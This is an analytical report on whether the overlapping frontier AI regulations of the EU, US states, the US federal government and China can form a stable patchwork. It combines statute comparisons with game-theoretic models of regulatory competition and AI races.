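# Whether a patchwork of AI regulation can be stable for frontier developers

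## The regimes and what a stable patchwork would mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 governments have been writing rules aimed at these companies, mostly out of concern that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control. The European Union has a statute that covers general-purpose models, three US states have passed laws, China regulates AI services offered to its public, and the US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. A company that offers one model worldwide can therefore answer to several authorities. Lawyers and legislators call this situation a patchwork.

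The rules overlap a good deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. It found that four measures recur across them: a written plan for handling severe risks (a safety framework), publication of that plan, assessment of each model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risks. It found much less agreement on which models, companies and harms the rules should cover.

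Whether a patchwork can last matters to companies deciding how to organise their compliance and to legislatures deciding whether their own laws are worth passing. Whether it is good is a separate question. A patchwork could last for decades while leaving serious risks unaddressed, or collapse within two years after improving companies' practices.

### The regimes in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. All these providers have documentation and copyright duties, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly, so a voluntary Code of Practice sets out measures that providers can use to show they comply. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European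 Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028.

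In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as substantially modelled on the other two. All three laws put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". California and New York define these as companies that train models above a very high compute threshold and, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

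| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amended 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Body that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
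| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Published accounts disagree about some of these dates. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027 as the effective date of New York's act, but the amending bill published by the New York State Senate sets 1 January 2027. The full text of California's SB 53, in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no effective date, so the default in the state's constitution applies: a statute takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period from enactment. Because SB 53 was signed in late September 2025, its effective date is 1 January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* also gives January 2026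 for SB 53. CSIS gives January 2027, possibly because the bill uses that date several times as a deadline for state agency reports. For Illinois, the bill digest in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers must file disclosures and protect whistleblowers from 2027, while the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

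The main penalties in California and New York apply to fewer companies than the duties do. Both statutes require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a report with each new model and to report serious incidents. The main penalty clause in each statute, which for New York appears in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), covers only large frontier developers. A small company that trained a very large model would have to meet these requirements in both states but could not be fined under those clauses.

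New York has gone further than California on registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's running costs. The state has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

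No federal statute governs frontier models, so there is no federal penalty specifically for unsafe development. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. Bills are pending in Congress. The federal government does have more general binding powers. CSIS records that an export control directive of 12 June 2026 barred people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

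China's central rules are binding and older than any of the US laws. The Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state, and regulators can order providers to suspend a service. These rules mainly affect Chinese developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. Strictly speaking, the patchwork for a US developer consists of the EU and the US states, while a Chinese developer faces China's rules and those of whichever foreign markets it enters.

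Government testing institutes are the remaining part of the patchwork. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models mostly because developers agree to let them. CSIS lists CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that ended such an agreement would not be fined, though its reputation or its dealings with government might suffer. New York is adding a state counterpart, a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks companies submit.

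Penalties differ greatly between these regimes. For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, while a first violation in New York or Illinois costs at most $1 million. New York charges $1,000 a day for failing to register, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of any assessment owed. State penalties accumulate across violations, and a lawsuit by an attorney general has costs beyond the fine. Even so, the state laws give a large company little reason to leave a market and, taken alone, only a modest financial reason to comply. Their effect depends more on publicity, the ban on false statements, and the state's power to enforce a company's published framework.

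Moving headquarters would also do little to help a developer avoid these rules. The EU's duties apply to developers that offer a model in the EU. New York's apply to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location.

### Two layers, and an authority above only one of them

AI rules differ internationally, between the EU, the United States, China and others, and also between states within the United States. These two layers of the patchwork can end in quite different ways.

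Congress can end the interstate part of the patchwork with an ordinary statute. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption), and Congress can choose how much state law to displace. A federal ceiling would bar states from requiring more than the federal rule does, while a federal floor would displace only weaker state rules, leaving stricter ones and some of the patchwork in place. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The president can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court or attach conditions to federal money, but displacing the law takes a statute or a court ruling.

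The states drafted their laws with this in mind. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let the state designate an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule, which developers can then follow to meet the state's reporting requirement. This limited form of mutual recognition would let part of the interstate layer merge into a federal system without a fight over preemption. SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, much as Congress might override California's own law.

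No legislature can abolish the differences between EU, US and Chinese rules, and a treaty binds only governments that accept it. Those differences can still shrink if governments copy one another or recognise one another's tests and filings, or if companies adopt a single practice everywhere. Within its own borders, the EU has already removed the equivalent of an interstate layer for general-purpose models, because the AI Office supervises them directly while national authorities deal with other AI systems.

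A federal ceiling would therefore relieve a US developer of state rules in California, New York and Illinois, but not of EU rules. If Congress set the ceiling low, it might also widen the gap between US and foreign rules.

### Equilibrium for developers and for governments

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player gains by changing course alone. Here, two kinds of player face different choices.

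A developer stays in a market if it earns more there than the market's rules cost it. Across its markets, it can run one practice that satisfies the strictest rule or a separate practice for each. Let E be the extra cost of applying the strictest rule where it is not required, and K the cost of maintaining separate practices. The developer prefers a single practice when E is smaller than K. For incident reporting, New York generally allows 72 hours and California 15 days, and a company that prepares every report within 72 hours will ordinarily meet both deadlines, so E is small and a second procedure would be wasteful. E could be far larger for a duty to withhold or redesign a product, and separate practices might then cost less.

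When a government decides how strict to be, it weighs the harm its rule would prevent and the political credit for preventing it against lost investment, delayed access to new models, enforcement costs and, for a US state, the risk of conflict with the federal government. Governments usually move first and companies adjust, so a government's choice should be judged stable if no other rule would leave the government better off once developers had responded to that rule.

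In symbols, let s be the list of strictness levels that governments have chosen, and a the list of developers' practices. The pair (s, a) is an equilibrium if, for every developer i and every alternative practice a′ᵢ,

πᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s) ≥ πᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s),

and if, for every government g and every alternative rule s′,

U_g(s_g, s₋g, a) ≥ U_g(s′, s₋g, a′).

Here π is a developer's profit, U is a government's valuation of the result, subscripts with a minus sign stand for everyone else's choices, and a′ is the set of practices developers would adopt if government g switched to s′. The definition allows strictness levels to differ. Governments that value safety or investment differently can settle at different levels and stay there, which makes a lasting patchwork conceivable.

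Developers also lobby, so they partly shape how strict a government's rules are. CSIS notes that the bills in both New York and California at one point included a duty to hire outside evaluators, which was later removed, in New York after fierce opposition. The fact that a law stays unchanged also proves little, because outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the legislature is content with the law or lacks the votes to change it.

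That second point applies strongly to Congress after the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. State laws may therefore survive the next two years because no coalition can displace them, but their survival would be fragile, since another election could end it.

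The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and the EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Developers have not yet shown how they will respond to much of the patchwork, so any equilibrium has yet to form.

### Surviving a shock

A patchwork is a stable equilibrium if, after a disturbance, companies and governments settle back into separate rules that nobody gains by abandoning alone. It is like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back when nudged, rather than one balanced on an upturned bowl. The rules themselves can change. If every state doubled its penalties after an accident and several states still had their own laws, the patchwork would have survived with stricter rules.

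The most relevant shocks seem to be elections, serious incidents, and sudden jumps in what models can do. An election changes what a government values, while an incident changes what everyone believes about the risk and perhaps what voters will tolerate. A jump in capability can have the same effect as an incident before any harm occurs, and it can also leave existing rules covering the wrong models.

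The spring of 2026 was a small test of the last sort. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos a restricted release amid reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House, which had opposed regulation of this kind, began to explore government review of the most capable models before release. The result, by June, was the voluntary scheme. CSIS reads the episode as evidence that the administration's deregulatory stance is firm but has limits. In the terms used here, the federal level was pushed towards a binding regime and then largely returned to its earlier position, though the export control directive of the same month shows that the return was not complete. One episode over a few months, at the level with the fewest rules to disturb, is weak evidence about the patchwork as a whole.

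The midterm elections are a larger shock, and their effects are still unfolding. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to set a floor by preempting only state laws less stringent than itself. The same elections gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, which could add more state laws to the interstate layer.

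### Four possible outcomes

Over the next several years, the patchwork could persist, converge on stricter rules, converge on weaker ones, or give way to a single authority. Each outcome would produce different signs at each layer.

| Outcome | What would point to it between US states | What would point to it between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting difference | Illinois keeps mandatory audits, California and New York go without, and Congress enacts no ceiling | The EU keeps its broader list of harms, US laws keep theirs narrow, and developers maintain separate practices |
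| Convergence upward | California or New York adopts mandatory audits, or other states take up the 72-hour deadline | Developers apply EU-grade evaluations worldwide, or other governments write them into law |
| Convergence downward | Legislatures cut duties or penalties in response to one another, to keep or attract the industry | The EU narrows its duties for general-purpose models and other governments follow |
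| Replacement by a single authority | Congress enacts a ceiling and state attorneys general stop enforcing | Governments give a joint body binding powers by treaty |

Real events will rarely fit one cell, as New York's amendment of the RAISE Act shows. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (previously $30 million). On penalties, this was convergence downward. But New York kept its much shorter reporting deadline, and CSIS notes that the amended act added loss of control to the risks that companies must address. Since a single bill moved in both directions, it makes sense to judge convergence provision by provision. The penalty cut was also one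 state moving to match another before its own law had taken effect. It would be premature to call that a race to the bottom, which would require governments to undercut one another in turn to win or keep the industry.

Similar state laws can also be mistaken for a unified regime. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have together established a de facto national compliance standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states and nationwide. That may well describe how companies behave. Legally, however, each state still has its own attorney general who can sue, office that receives reports and legislature that can amend the law, and any one of them can reopen a difference that the others regard as settled. This convergence lowers the cost of the patchwork to developers, and so perhaps their desire for a federal ceiling, but it does not give any single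 body authority over the rules.

The four outcomes can also combine. CSIS found agreement on procedure but disagreement on scope, and if that pattern holds, some provisions would converge while the rest would continue to differ. None of the four outcomes by itself makes AI safer or less safe. A single federal authority could be stricter than any state or laxer than all of them, and a group of governments could converge on stricter paperwork requirements that don't reduce risk.

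## Models of regulatory competition

Theories of regulatory competition make two opposite predictions about rules that differ between jurisdictions. Governments may relax their rules one after another to attract an industry, until the laxest jurisdiction sets the standard. Or companies that want to sell in a large, strict market may adopt its rules everywhere, so that the strictest jurisdiction sets the standard. Either outcome would end the patchwork. Simple models help show when either prediction holds and when differences between rules can last. The worked examples below use invented figures, not estimates.

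### The developer's choice

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in a market that has just adopted a strict rule. It can apply the rule to its product worldwide, which costs $40 million a year. It can make a separate version for the strict market, which costs $90 million a year including compliance there. Or it can leave the market and give up the $2 billion.

| Choice | Yearly result if worldwide compliance costs $40 million | Yearly result if it costs $300 million |
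|---|---|---|
| Apply the strict rule everywhere | $1,960 million | $1,700 million |
| Make a separate version | $1,910 million | $1,910 million |
| Leave the market | $0 | $0 |

If worldwide compliance costs $40 million a year, a single worldwide practice is cheapest, so the developer follows the strict rule even in places that never adopted it. If it costs $300 million, the developer saves $210 million a year by making a separate version for the strict jurisdiction, and the rule has no effect elsewhere. Leaving that jurisdiction would make sense only if its market were much smaller. In a market worth $60 million a year, the developer would stay if worldwide compliance cost $40 million but leave if it cost $300 million, because even the separate version, at $90 million a year, would lose money.

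Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, work out what these costs consist of. The fixed cost of learning to comply drops out of the choice between one version and two, since a developer that stays pays it either way. That leaves profits outside the strict market. Put in symbols, a single version is the better choice when

R_c − v_c > R_n − v_n − f − D.

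Here R is revenue outside the strict market, v is the running cost of compliance there, and the subscripts mark the compliant and non-compliant versions. The fixed cost of meeting other jurisdictions' rules separately is f, and the cost of duplicating production is D. E, the extra cost of applying the strict rule where nobody requires it, is lost revenue plus extra running costs. K, the cost of separate practices, is f plus D. E can be negative if customers abroad take compliance as a sign of quality, because the compliant version may then earn more than the non-compliant one.

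D depends on how early in development the two versions have to split, which Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. A rule about training data might force a developer to train two models, while a rule that chatbots must identify themselves needs only a line of text in one country's interface. Tesla forked late when it used a software update to reduce Autopilot features in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

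Developers can also launch later in the strict market than elsewhere, an option the table leaves out. This puts off the cost of compliance while keeping most of the revenue. A single version for all markets is sometimes impossible, although Siegmann and Anderljung assume, as a simplification, that a product that meets EU rules meets everyone else's. If two jurisdictions make contradictory demands, such as each requiring that its residents' data stay within its borders, the developer has to separate at least part of its operations.

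### Selling a model and building one

A market-access rule applies when a developer offers a model in a territory, wherever it built the model. Other rules cover training and research done in a territory, even if the resulting product is offered elsewhere.

Whether moving helps a developer depends on whether a rule applies to development or to sale. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year, and moving the affected work abroad would cost $250 million once. If the rule applies to development, the move pays for itself in two and a half years. If it applies to sale, the move saves nothing, because the developer owes the same duties when it sells into the jurisdiction from abroad.

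The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was mainly a market-access rule. Siegmann and Anderljung describe the draft as covering producers of systems whose output people used in the EU, but not exports. They warned that research would probably leave the EU if the law regulated research and development directly, whether or not a product reached the market. New York's act covers both development and deployment, so a developer that moved its research out of New York would still be subject to the act while it offered its models to people there.

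Industries also differ in how easily they can move. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling digital tokens, after US authorities signalled stricter enforcement in July 2017. It gives two reasons to expect issuers to move to Europe: people anywhere could buy the tokens, and relocating was potentially cheap. A frontier developer would also have to consider its research staff and data centres. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that added costs are more likely to affect where manufacturers build new plants than to make them move existing ones. If the same holds for data centres, any move away from strict rules would be slow and hard to detect.

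Market-access rules have gaps too. A rule triggered only by sale does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. It also gives a government little leverage over a developer that publishes a model's weights abroad and has no sales in the government's territory to lose.

### The governments' game

Now let two governments, A and B, each choose a strict or a lax rule. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

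| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A lax | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If only one of two governments is lax, it attracts investment. The strict government loses investment and still bears some risk from models built in the other's jurisdiction. If both are lax, neither gains an advantage and both bear the risk.

Government A does better by being lax, whatever government B does. If B is strict, laxity gives A 1 instead of 0, and if B is lax, it gives A −1 instead of −2. B faces the same choice, so both governments are lax and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both were strict. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, uses this model, the prisoner's dilemma, to describe the AI race.

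In a race to the bottom, one government relaxes its rule slightly, another undercuts it, and each cut looks worthwhile to the government that makes it. This can happen only if companies can escape a rule by moving and governments value the industry enough to give up some of the protection the rule provides.

Suppose instead that each strict government has a market-access rule, so developers based in the lax country must meet the strict country's requirements to sell there. Being lax then attracts little investment, but the lax country still bears the risk from models used at home. The payoff from being the only lax country falls from 1 to −1.

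| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| A lax | −1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does best by matching B. If B is strict, strictness gives A 0 rather than −1, and if B is lax, laxity gives A −1 rather than −2. There are therefore two equilibria, one with both governments strict and one with both lax. Which one they reach depends not only on the payoffs but also on where they start and what they expect of each other. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be strict. A's expected payoff is −2(1 − p) from strictness and −1 from laxity, so A chooses strictness when p is above one half. If both governments are strict but one begins to doubt that the other will remain so, it could turn lax and end an arrangement that both preferred.

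These results depend on the lone strict government's payoff of −2. If the market-access rule also protected that government, raising its payoff to −0.5, each government would do better by being strict, whatever the other did.

In these games, two identical governments always end up with the same rule. A lasting patchwork appears once they differ. Suppose A hosts most of the developers and has the payoffs of the first table, so it prefers to be lax. B hosts few, so it has little investment to lose or attract. It gets −0.5 when strict alone and −1 whenever it is lax, so it prefers to be strict whatever A does. A ends up lax and B strict, and neither gains by changing alone. The United States and the EU look somewhat like this pair, since most frontier developers are American. The difference in rules would disappear, though, if B's market mattered so much to A's developers that A's payoff from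 being lax alone fell below zero.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, argue that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to advance national interests, while companies behave strategically and sometimes try to capture the regulatory framework. Both must weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If a government ignores foreign differences, companies may exploit them, but if every government extends its own rules to close the gaps, companies face overlapping demands. Lancieri and colleagues expect pressure for harmonisation within clubs of countries with similar interests, but they also expect high stakes and conflicting interests to push countries towards isolation. Their argument draws on the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, and it suggests a patchwork of blocs more than convergence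 on one rule.

### Bradford's conditions and frontier AI

The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory of the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. In her account, companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU when the EU has a large market, the capacity to regulate and a preference for strict rules. The regulated activity must also be hard to move to other markets (inelasticity), and it must be impractical for companies to offer different versions of a product in different markets (non-divisibility). Siegmann and Anderljung broadened several of these conditions and tentatively concluded that parts of the draft AI Act would probably spread. Frontier models meet some of the conditions better than others.

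The EU market is large enough to matter. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at at least 15%, and cite a Commission estimate of about 22%. Both figures predate ChatGPT. They add that an industry of a few multinational companies favours the Brussels effect, because large companies can absorb fixed costs and find it easier to settle on the same compliance strategy. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that AI will stay as concentrated as internet platforms. That objection is weaker for frontier developers, since few companies can afford to train the largest models. Crum's political objection seems more serious. Market size gives the EU leverage over companies, but a foreign government can push back on their behalf, and he notes that resistance to EU digital rules has featured prominently in US communications since President Trump's re-election.

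The EU's record on regulatory capacity is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung credit it with expertise and large fines, but criticise the draft Act for requiring training data to be complete and free of errors, which is close to impossible. They also cite the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found in 2021 that 98% of major privacy cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The AI Office avoids that bottleneck because it supervises general-purpose models directly.

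EU rules can change conduct abroad only where they demand something that local rules do not, though they need not be the toughest on every point. No US state had a frontier AI law when Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, but three do now. A developer that follows a single practice worldwide may therefore combine requirements from several places, only some of them from the EU.

Inelasticity holds for consumers, who will not move abroad to use a different chatbot. It is less certain for business customers, who can move some operations, and for developers, who can delay a launch. Developers could also, in principle, leave a market. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might leave the EU. For a developer with large European revenue, leaving would be worthwhile only if a rule were very costly.

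Non-divisibility varies most from one duty to the next. A developer that protects a model's weights against theft protects them for every market at once. An evaluation of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is informative wherever the developer offers that model. These duties apply to the model before any regional version exists, so a developer gains little by confining them to Europe. But it can switch off a feature or add a filter for European users alone. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels effect likely for some general-purpose models, depending on whether the Act would cover them and whether compliance would require developers to split off a regional version early in development. The final Act does cover them, but whether compliance requires an early split still has to be determined for each duty.

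Crum surveys critics who doubt that the EU AI Act will set a global standard. Alex Engler expects companies to vary in how well they can avoid its requirements or separate their EU operations. Ugo Pagallo points to ambiguities in the text and to technology that may outpace it. Asress Gikay argues that over-regulation will drive innovation away from Europe. The survey also includes the objection that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights through product-safety law, so a successful Brussels effect could spread a model that protects those rights poorly.

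Crum himself expects something closer to "experimentalist governance", a theory in which independent jurisdictions facing a shared problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. They may converge on what works but keep different rules where their circumstances differ. He finds the AI Act largely procedural and open-ended, which fits this theory better than it fits the export of a finished standard. Experimentalist governance also drops the payoff tables' assumption that governments already know what each choice will bring.

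Siegmann and Anderljung describe how multinationals that already follow EU rules can lobby their home governments for equivalent ones, so that local competitors bear the same costs. They found this common for US and Californian rules but knew of only one EU example, an environmental management scheme. Governments may also copy EU law because they think it is well designed, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, or because trade terms reward them for it.

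### What AI race models add

Most formal models of AI races concern competing developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models pairs of developers racing through W rounds of work towards a large prize B, earning a smaller benefit b along the way. A developer can take safety precautions at cost c and proceed at speed 1, or skip them and proceed at a faster speed s. If it skips them throughout, a disaster wipes out its gains with probability p_r. Unsafe work may also be detected in any round, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round. This chance of detection represents regulation. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, developers tend to imitate strategies that earn more.

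When the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, speed decides the outcome. Two safe developers share the prize after W rounds, while two unsafe ones share it s times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Developers are therefore better off all being safe than all being unsafe when 1 > s(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1 − 1/s. But developers that imitate each other come to choose safety only above a higher threshold, p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

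When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the risk thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make developers choose safety without regulation. Han and colleagues find that regulation helps between the thresholds, where all developers would gain from safety but competition leads them away from it. They also find that below 33%, taking risks produces more benefit than safety, and regulation could reduce that benefit.

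Developers face the prisoner's dilemma again when the probability of disaster is 50%. Two safe developers get 1 each, a lone unsafe developer gets 1.5 while its safe rival gets 0, and two unsafe developers get 0.75 each. At 70%, a lone unsafe developer gets only 0.9, so safety becomes the best reply to a safe rival, as in the governments' game with a market-access rule. Developers still drift towards unsafe work, because against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals it averages 0.675, compared with 0.5 for safe work.

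If the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, so safe and conditionally safe developers do better, particularly where detection is likely. Han and colleagues also identify conditions in which encouraging risk-taking would raise welfare, but they measure welfare by the average payoff of the developers in the race. Although their results hold when competitors share the damage from a disaster, the measure does not count losses to people outside the race, who are the main concern of frontier AI laws.

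*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe conduct can lower welfare in some short AI development races by suppressing beneficial innovation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies in a chain of development that invest in both safety and performance. A weak minimum safety standard can leave the product less safe than no standard at all. Some other standards make both companies better off because each can rely on the other to keep to its stated strategy. The gains are greatest when regulation covers the whole chain. A patchwork in which one authority sets a low standard for only one of the companies could therefore be less effective than its rules appear when considered separately.

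*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models competition between two states that can race or agree to limits. A state that breaks the agreement improves its chance of winning but restarts the race, which raises the risk of catastrophe for both. Roughly, a state stays in if the agreement's reduction in that risk, multiplied by the loss the state would suffer in a catastrophe, exceeds the gain in its chance of winning from defecting, multiplied by the value of winning. If defecting adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning and the agreement removes five percentage points of catastrophic risk, a state stays only if it considers catastrophe more than twice as bad as winning is good. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also proposes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Any such agreement needs verification,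 and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats states' willingness to accept the necessary monitoring as a key uncertainty.

A theory of the patchwork would need to combine mobile developers with several competing regulators, and none of these models does. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) proposed combining them by treating each regulatory bloc as an island, letting developers move to islands that suit them, and letting regulators imitate more successful islands. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which used language models as players in a regulation game, still left competition between regulators to future work.

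### Does strictness drive development abroad?

Many opponents of AI regulation assume the payoffs in the first government table, where the strict country slows its own developers or loses them, and a rival takes the lead. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its assumptions. He argues that a lead gained through deregulation does not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He cites the performance gap between US and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also denies that regulation slows developers much, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and regulated markets attract investment. He adds that deregulation leaves every country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that nobody can control.

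If Abiri is right that leads are brief, a country gains less from being lax alone than governments think. Once that gain falls below zero, mutual strictness becomes an equilibrium. But fast diffusion also hurts a country that is strict alone, because it soon faces the same dangerous capabilities from abroad, so its payoff of −2 may not improve. And if a country does gain from being lax alone, governments could know that mutual laxity is bad for everyone and still deregulate, so showing them this will not change their behaviour.

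The evidence on whether companies move is indirect. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. Much of that evidence comes from industries whose products and moving costs differ from those of AI developers. Siegmann and Anderljung found the evidence on EU privacy law weak and inconclusive. Interviews with German start-ups did not settle whether the law had helped or hindered innovation, while other research found that it favoured large companies. Neither body of work measures whether a frontier developer would relocate a training run. On theory alone, relocation is a more plausible response to rules on development than to rules on sale.

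### Payoffs and harms across borders

The models' predictions depend on payoffs that nobody has measured well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that few studies try to quantify the effects of AI regulation. It also questions whether models should start from a race for a single prize, since several advanced AI systems may coexist. Compliance costs are probably the easiest payoff to estimate, yet Siegmann and Anderljung report estimates ranging from 6% to 17% of development costs for high-risk systems under the draft AI Act. The value of attracting a frontier developer, or of avoiding a catastrophe, is much harder to estimate, and a modest change in either can turn a race to the bottom into a game with two equilibria.

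Harms that cross borders create another difficulty because a government may count only the damage to its own people. Suppose a model built in country A has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, half of it in country B. Preventing the accident is worth $100 million a year to the two countries together but only $50 million to A. If a rule that would prevent it costs A $70 million a year, A will have no reason to adopt the rule unless B pays part of the cost, regulates A's developers as a condition of selling in B, or persuades A to consider damage abroad.

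## Comparing the legal texts

The payoff tables above treat a government's rule as either strict or lax, but real rules are strict on some points and lax on others. A developer can follow a single practice everywhere only if the rules are compatible on every point. Comparing the texts shows how compatible they are and which differences a developer or a legislature might still want to remove.

### Nine frameworks side by side

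CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six are state bills. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are now law, while bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending. The governor vetoed the sixth, California's far more demanding SB 1047, in September 2024. The other three texts are the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice; the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024; and Anthropic's proposed transparency framework. CSIS chose Anthropic's document over those of Google and OpenAI because Anthropic wrote it for lawmakers and published it while they were debating the main state bills.

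This choice of texts affects the result. New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California, so agreement among the three counts for less than agreement among three independent legislatures would. Two of the other texts are light voluntary documents that companies wrote or helped to negotiate, and CSIS included no Chinese rule.

All nine contain the four measures described earlier: a safety framework, its publication (often with redactions), risk assessment and risk reduction. The three state laws also list the same ten topics for the framework to cover, among them capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" them, so a vague framework might satisfy California's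 law but not New York's.

The texts agree less on measures beyond these four. CSIS found security requirements in every text except Anthropic's, and whistleblower protection in every text except the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments. Most of the texts require incident reports, but Michigan's bill lets the developer decide whether and how to make them. Only SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk, but New York's legislators removed that ban.

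According to CSIS, the texts agree on how to govern a model but differ on what to govern. They differ, for instance, on how much harm counts as a catastrophe and which businesses have duties. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers.

### What the statutes require

Some of CSIS's details don't match the laws as enacted. CSIS gives Illinois a normal reporting deadline of 15 days, but the act sets 72 hours, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms. CSIS also treats Illinois as requiring outside evaluation of models. The act requires an outside audit of whether the developer has complied with its legal duties, and an auditor could find full compliance without testing the model. Although CSIS warns that evaluators could face penalties, the Illinois penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

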